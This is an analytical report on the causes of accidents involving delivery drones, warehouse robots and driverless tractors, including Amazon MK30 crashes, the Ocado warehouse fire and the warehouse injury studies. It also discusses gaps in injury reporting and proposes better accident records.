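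Amazon called Bloomberg's report misleading and said it was irresponsible to assume the old system would have prevented the crashes. It also said it had found ways to replicate the removed sensors. But if the source described the vote correctly, the older design would probably have withstood this error. Software alone might also have caught it, because even an unpowered drone needs about 3.7 seconds to fall 66 m, so a reading that drops to zero faster can't be real. Amazon has since added other sensor inputs so that one wrong lidar reading can't cause a crash.

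None of these accounts identifies a learned model as part of the cause, but the OECD's *Amazon Drone Incident* (2025), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, attributes the crashes to an "AI malfunction". A researcher who counted such entries without checking them would overestimate how often learned models cause accidents.

A British crash had a similar cause, according to the AAIB, the UK's air accident investigator. A Phoenix Wings Orca drone took off while a second handheld controller, meant for a safety pilot, was still set to "disarm". Because of a software bug, the motors lost power as soon as the drone came within that controller's range. The emergency parachute stopped working too, and the drone fell from 60 m. The stated cause doesn't involve a machine-learning component. A parachute is most useful when the motors have no power, so the command that stops the motors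 shouldn't also disable the parachute.

### Obstacles missing from the map

On October 1, 2025, two of Amazon's MK30 drones hit the same construction crane in Tolleson, Arizona, during commercial service. Ground crews normally scanned the surroundings from a rooftop twice a day. The table combines the NTSB's facts from the entries for each drone, *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N579PA* (2025) and *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N791PA* (2025), on NTSB Reports, an independent website that republishes the agency's records.

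| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 5:30 | The crane arrives at the building site |
| 6:58 | Amazon's crew scans the area and finds no obstructions |
| 7:30–8:00 | Workers put up the crane |
| 9:47 | The first drone departs |
| 9:49 | The first drone hits the crane |
| 9:56 | The second drone departs |
| 9:58 | The second drone hits the crane |
| About midday | The next scan is due |

The drones' planned altitude was about 200 feet, and the crane reached about 197 feet. With two scans a day, a crane that goes up after the morning scan can stand in the flight path for hours. This crane was up by 8:00, almost two hours before the first crash, so hourly scans would probably have found it in time. They could still miss a crane that goes up just before a drone arrives.

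The second crash was easier to prevent, because that drone took off more than seven minutes after the first one stopped sending data. If Amazon had grounded its other drones as soon as the data stopped, the second drone wouldn't have hit the crane, even if nobody at Amazon had known the crane was there.

Amazon said it was confident that the drones and their technology had no fault, and it added visual inspections for moving obstructions such as cranes, according to Fox Business' *Amazon delivery drones crash into crane, prompting NTSB, FAA investigation*. If Amazon is right, both drones flew into a crane while working as designed. A list of component faults would not include this kind of accident, but analysts using STPA could find it by asking when a command to keep flying becomes dangerous.

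It is unclear whether a learned component contributed. The MK30 has a perception system that looks for a clear landing spot in an emergency, and such systems usually include learned models. The NTSB's factual reports don't give a probable cause or say whether this system detected the crane, or whether Amazon had designed it to detect obstacles at cruising height.

Obstacles can also be left out by mistake during planning. NTSB Reports (2026) describes a Pelican Cargo drone that hit a tree while descending to land. Its planning software contained the wrong height for the trees, and the operator had overlooked one about 15 feet taller than the others. The NTSB named the wrong height as the probable cause and noted that the drone had no lidar or similar sensor that could have detected the tree. The investigators don't mention a learned component.

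Thin cables are harder to map and detect. A cable 1 cm thick and 10 m away is less than one pixel thick in a camera image 1,000 pixels wide with a 90-degree view. In November 2025, an MK30 clipped an overhead internet cable in Waco, Texas, after a delivery. According to Fox Business' *Amazon investigated by FAA after delivery drone strikes internet cable*, the strike triggered a "safe contingent landing", the drone's emergency landing function. No one was injured.

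A similar accident ended worse a year later. On November 20, 2026, an MK30 hit a fiber-optic cable while climbing after a delivery in Huntington Woods, Michigan. It lost a propeller, struck a neighbor's garage and became entangled in power lines, according to Mint's *FAA launches probe after Amazon delivery drone strikes Michigan home garage*. Nobody was hurt, but the drone weighs almost 80 pounds, and the garage's owner said his family might have been in the yard on a summer night.

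WXYZ's *Amazon delivery drone crashes into Huntington Woods neighborhood after hitting fiber-optic cable* quotes Michael Healander, whose company helps coordinate drone traffic, including Amazon's. He said some locations aren't mapped well enough and suggested better detection on the drone itself. Better onboard detection would also help drones avoid cranes, since it doesn't depend on an up-to-date map.

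The emergency landing function also needs testing, which carries its own risks. In February 2025, Amazon's staff placed a cart in an MK30's delivery area at a test range and flew another drone above it to see how the function would respond. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) records a collision that caused substantial damage to the MK30.

### A worker struck during a repair

On June 12, 2021, a worker was servicing an automated guided vehicle (AGV), a driverless vehicle that usually follows fixed routes. Another AGV drove up and hit him with its forks, breaking his leg. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Struck By AGV And Sustains Broken Leg* gives this account, citing a record from OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator.

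The account doesn't explain why the second vehicle failed to stop. Its sensors may not have covered the area in front of the forks, or someone may have switched off its protection. Its route may also have passed the repair spot because nobody had entered the repair in the traffic software. Each of these causes would need a different remedy. The account doesn't describe the vehicle's controls either, so it is unclear whether a learned component was involved, although AGVs that follow fixed routes have little need for one.

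The usual precaution during repairs is to switch off the machine and lock its power supply. This protects the worker from that machine but not from others nearby. In a warehouse with many mobile robots, staff also need to close the surrounding area to traffic or move the broken robot elsewhere before they start work.

This danger could grow as warehouses add robots. Amazon says that sites with advanced robotics need 30% more reliability, maintenance and engineering employees (IBTimes UK, *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots*, 2026). Robots may therefore keep some workers out of danger while bringing others into areas where the normal barriers are open. Because the danger arises when normal operation stops, accident-free hours of normal operation are a poor measure of this risk.

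### The fire at Ocado's warehouse

On July 16, 2021, a fire broke out at the online supermarket Ocado's warehouse in Erith, London. Robots there move along a grid to collect groceries. The company told Bateman (2021) that three of them had crashed into each other (*Ocado warehouse fire caused by robot collision delays online food orders*). About 800 workers left the building and around 100 firefighters attended. Logistics Matters' *Fire at Ocado’s Erith CFC* (2021) reported no injuries.

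The cause is less certain than many headlines suggested. In a statement quoted by Logistics Manager, Ocado said only that the fire "appears" to have come from the collision, and the London Fire Brigade said at the time that the cause was unclear. Ocado's statement also doesn't explain why the robots collided or how the collision started a fire. A faulty wheel, an error in the traffic software and an object on the grid would all be consistent with the statement. None of the reports mentions a learned model.

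The fire damaged less than 1% of the grid, according to ITPro's *Ocado bot collision causes warehouse fire*, but Ocado had to cancel thousands of orders. A 2019 fire that started in a recharging robot did far more damage, destroying the company's warehouse in Andover. Battery fires also followed the crane collisions in Arizona. A hazard analysis that considers only whether a robot might hit someone would therefore miss fire, one of the main dangers of a collision between two robots.

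### What the accidents have in common

In both the Oregon and Arizona drone accidents, something changed after the safety checks. In Oregon, the new software behaved differently from the old, and in Arizona, the crane went up after the morning scan. Companies often retrain learned models, so robots that use them are especially exposed to this problem unless the companies repeat the safety tests before each release.

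Both sites also lost a second drone within ten minutes of the first. When robots share the same software and map, one error can affect all of them. A human driver who misjudges the rain doesn't cause other drivers to make the same mistake. A fleet therefore needs a way to pause after the first unexplained failure.

Investigators haven't named a learned model as the cause of any of these accidents. This is only weak evidence that learned models are safe, because some of the machines may not have used one in a way that could have caused the accident, and the public records describe the software only briefly. To find out whether a network failed to detect the crane, an investigator would need the drone's camera images, the network's output and the exact model version.

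### Injuries in Amazon's robotic warehouses

Most sprains and strains never lead to an investigation, so researchers have to look for them in injury records. *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2025) compared Amazon's robotic warehouses with its conventional ones, partly using data on more than 150 warehouses from 2016 to 2019.

The researchers counted an injury as severe if the worker had to miss work, for example because of a broken bone. Non-severe injuries, such as sprains, strains and repetitive-motion problems, often led to lighter duties, according to *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer*, an account from George Mason University, one of the researchers' universities. The robotic warehouses had 40% fewer severe injuries but 77% more non-severe ones.

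The effect on the total depends on how common each kind was to begin with. If a conventional warehouse has $S$ severe and $N$ non-severe injuries, the change in the total is

$$-0.40\,S + 0.77\,N$$

The total injury rate rises if the initial rate of non-severe injuries is more than about 52% of the initial rate of severe ones. For example, with four injuries of each kind per 100 workers, the total would rise from 8 to about 9.5. With eight severe injuries and two non-severe ones, it would fall from 10 to about 8.3.

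Robots take over much of the heavy lifting and long-distance walking, which could explain the fall in severe injuries. But Amazon didn't choose at random which warehouses would get robots. The warehouses with robots may have been newer, handled smaller goods or employed less experienced workers, and these differences could also affect injuries.

The definitions could also explain part of the result. A sprained wrist counts as severe if the worker stays at home, but as non-severe if the warehouse offers them a desk job for a week instead. A robotic warehouse with more light work to offer would therefore report fewer severe injuries and more non-severe ones, even if its workers got hurt just as often.

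Burtch and colleagues attribute at least part of the rise in non-severe injuries to a faster pace of work. The rise was especially sharp during busy periods such as Prime Day and the winter holidays. The researchers also analyzed thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. Workers at robotic sites described the work as less exhausting, but some reported picking targets two to three times as high as those at conventional sites.

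Neither piece of evidence is conclusive by itself, because busy periods also bring overtime and new staff, and people who post about their jobs may not be typical. But both fit the researchers' explanation, and the researchers claim only that pace accounts for part of the increase.

The higher targets could also let a company present the result more favorably, by counting injuries per item instead of per hour. Suppose that the 77% increase is per hour worked and that workers at robotic sites pick twice as many items an hour. Non-severe injuries per item would then be about 12% lower than at conventional sites. The company could truthfully report that decrease, even though each worker would face a higher risk of such injuries during a shift.

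### Robots in fenced areas

From 2016 to 2019, Amazon's warehouse robots were mostly conventional machines that carried shelves inside fenced areas. Workers stood at the edge and picked items from the shelves the robots brought. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether robots with learned policies will hit people. Proteus, which moves among staff, and the robots that run FAR-1 came later.

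The study is better evidence of how robots change people's jobs, which matters for newer machines too. A scanner can stop a robot when someone gets too close, but it can't prevent a shoulder strain from repeated reaching, and no certificate for a robot's safety functions covers that risk.

Amazon's Vulcan arm could reduce injuries by taking over the highest and lowest shelves, where people have to climb or crouch. Workers would then spend all day on the middle shelves. Burtch and colleagues identify less varied work as another possible cause of injuries, so Amazon would need to check whether fewer awkward reaches make up for more repetition. If people work faster without the highest shelves, as Hudson and colleagues expect, they will also make more movements per hour.

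### The dispute over Amazon's injury rates

The Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of labor unions, found that serious injury rates at Amazon's US warehouses in 2024 were nearly double those elsewhere in the industry. Amazon replies that its recordable incident rate fell by 43% from 2019 to 2025. IBTimes UK reports both claims, which are compatible.

| Source | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
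| Burtch and colleagues | Amazon's robotic and conventional warehouses, partly with data from 2016 to 2019 | 40% fewer severe and 77% more non-severe injuries at robotic sites |
| Strategic Organizing Center | Amazon's US warehouses and other US warehouses in 2024 | Serious injury rate nearly double |
| Amazon | Its own operations worldwide in 2019 and 2025 | Recordable rate 43% lower, lost-time rate 70% lower |

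In US statistics, a recordable injury is generally one that requires more than first aid or affects a person's ability to work. The usual rate is

$$\text{rate} = \frac{\text{recordable cases} \times 200{,}000}{\text{hours worked}}$$

because 100 full-time employees work about 200,000 hours a year. If a company's rate fell by 43%, from 10 to 5.7, it would still be nearly double the rate of competitors at 3. The coalition's figure compares Amazon with other companies, while Amazon's figure compares the company with its own past.

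If the coalition counts injuries that lead to restricted duties as "serious", its figure includes many that Burtch and colleagues would call non-severe. Amazon's figure, meanwhile, is a worldwide average, so it could improve because of changes outside the US warehouses.

Amazon's two percentages also suggest that less severe injuries fell more slowly. Lost-time injuries, which make people miss work, are part of the recordable total. If they made up half of that total in 2019, a 70% fall in their rate and a 43% fall overall would mean the rate of other recordable injuries fell by only 16%. If they made up more than about 61%, the rate of other injuries must have risen. This resembles the pattern in the study, but robots may not be the reason. Offering injured workers more light duties would produce a similar change.

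None of these figures isolates the effect of robots on Amazon's current injury rate. A December 2024 settlement with the US Department of Labor requires Amazon to improve ergonomic protections at covered sites, but it didn't establish that robots had caused the strain. Amazon could show the effect more directly by publishing injuries and hours worked for each building, along with the type of robots in use and the jobs of the injured workers.

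### No separate count for driverless tractors

Injury rates for autonomous and ordinary tractors on farms can't be compared yet. The advisory committee that California set up to review its tractor rule found almost no injury data on autonomous tractors, because injury records don't separate them from ordinary ones. If a driverless tractor ran over a worker, the record might list only a tractor accident.

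US rules also exempt most employers with ten or fewer workers from keeping regular injury logs, so many farms don't appear in the usual records. The lack of recorded injuries could mean that the machines are safe, that few of them work near people, or that the records don't identify the machines.

Benefits as well as dangers could be going unrecorded. A tractor that rolls over with nobody on board may injure no one, so the accident won't appear in injury records. To find out whether driverless tractors save lives, researchers would need to compare deaths and injuries per working hour for driverless and driven tractors, including injuries to people on the ground.

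Adding a "no driver on board" box to injury forms would help count accidents involving driverless machines. Operating hours should be easier to collect, because a driverless tractor's computer can log when it is working. However, the log would also need to record when people were in the field.

### Records that would make rates calculable

Delivery drones already have a reporting requirement, but it leaves out many events. The US Federal Aviation Administration told WXYZ that operators must report incidents with a serious injury or more than $500 in property damage, not counting the drone. In the Tolleson accident, two drones flew into a crane beside a working crew. Inspectors found paint marks on the crane but no structural damage, so the accident might have fallen below that threshold.

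The number of flights is also growing. Amazon says its drones now deliver nearly 6,000 packages a day. At that rate, an accident that happens once in 100,000 deliveries would occur about every 17 days, and one that happens once in a million would occur about every five and a half months. But the public doesn't have a complete count of accidents. Unnamed sources told WXYZ that the Huntington Woods crash wasn't the drone program's first emergency in Michigan, but Amazon hasn't confirmed any others.

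A useful reporting system would collect the same information from every operator:

| Information | Why investigators need it |
|---|---|
| Operating hours, including hours with people nearby | To turn a number of accidents into a rate |
| Near misses, with a fixed definition | To find dangers before someone gets hurt |
| Software and model versions | To detect an update that made the robot less safe |
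| Work in progress, such as a repair | To find risks outside normal operation |
| Safety functions that were off or missing | To find out why nothing stopped the accident |
| The part that failed, and whether it was learned | To separate model errors from other faults |

Near misses are useful because they are more common than injuries. Operators could define one as any time a person is within a moving robot's stopping distance. The robot can log some of these, but operators also need worker reports or separate cameras to count those it fails to detect. Regulators should be careful about ranking companies by these counts, since the company that looks hardest for near misses may appear to have the most dangerous robots.

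Recording the software version can reveal a problem that a fleet-wide average would hide. Suppose an old version had 8 near misses in 400,000 hours and a new one had 4 in 50,000 hours. The combined rate of one per 37,500 hours may not seem alarming, but the new version's rate is one per 12,500 hours, four times the old version's rate of one per 50,000. If the two versions were equally safe, the new one would do this badly only about 4% of the time. If the company counted only injuries, 50,000 hours without one would rule out only injury rates above about one per 17,000 hours, and the company might keep using the worse version until somebody got hurt.
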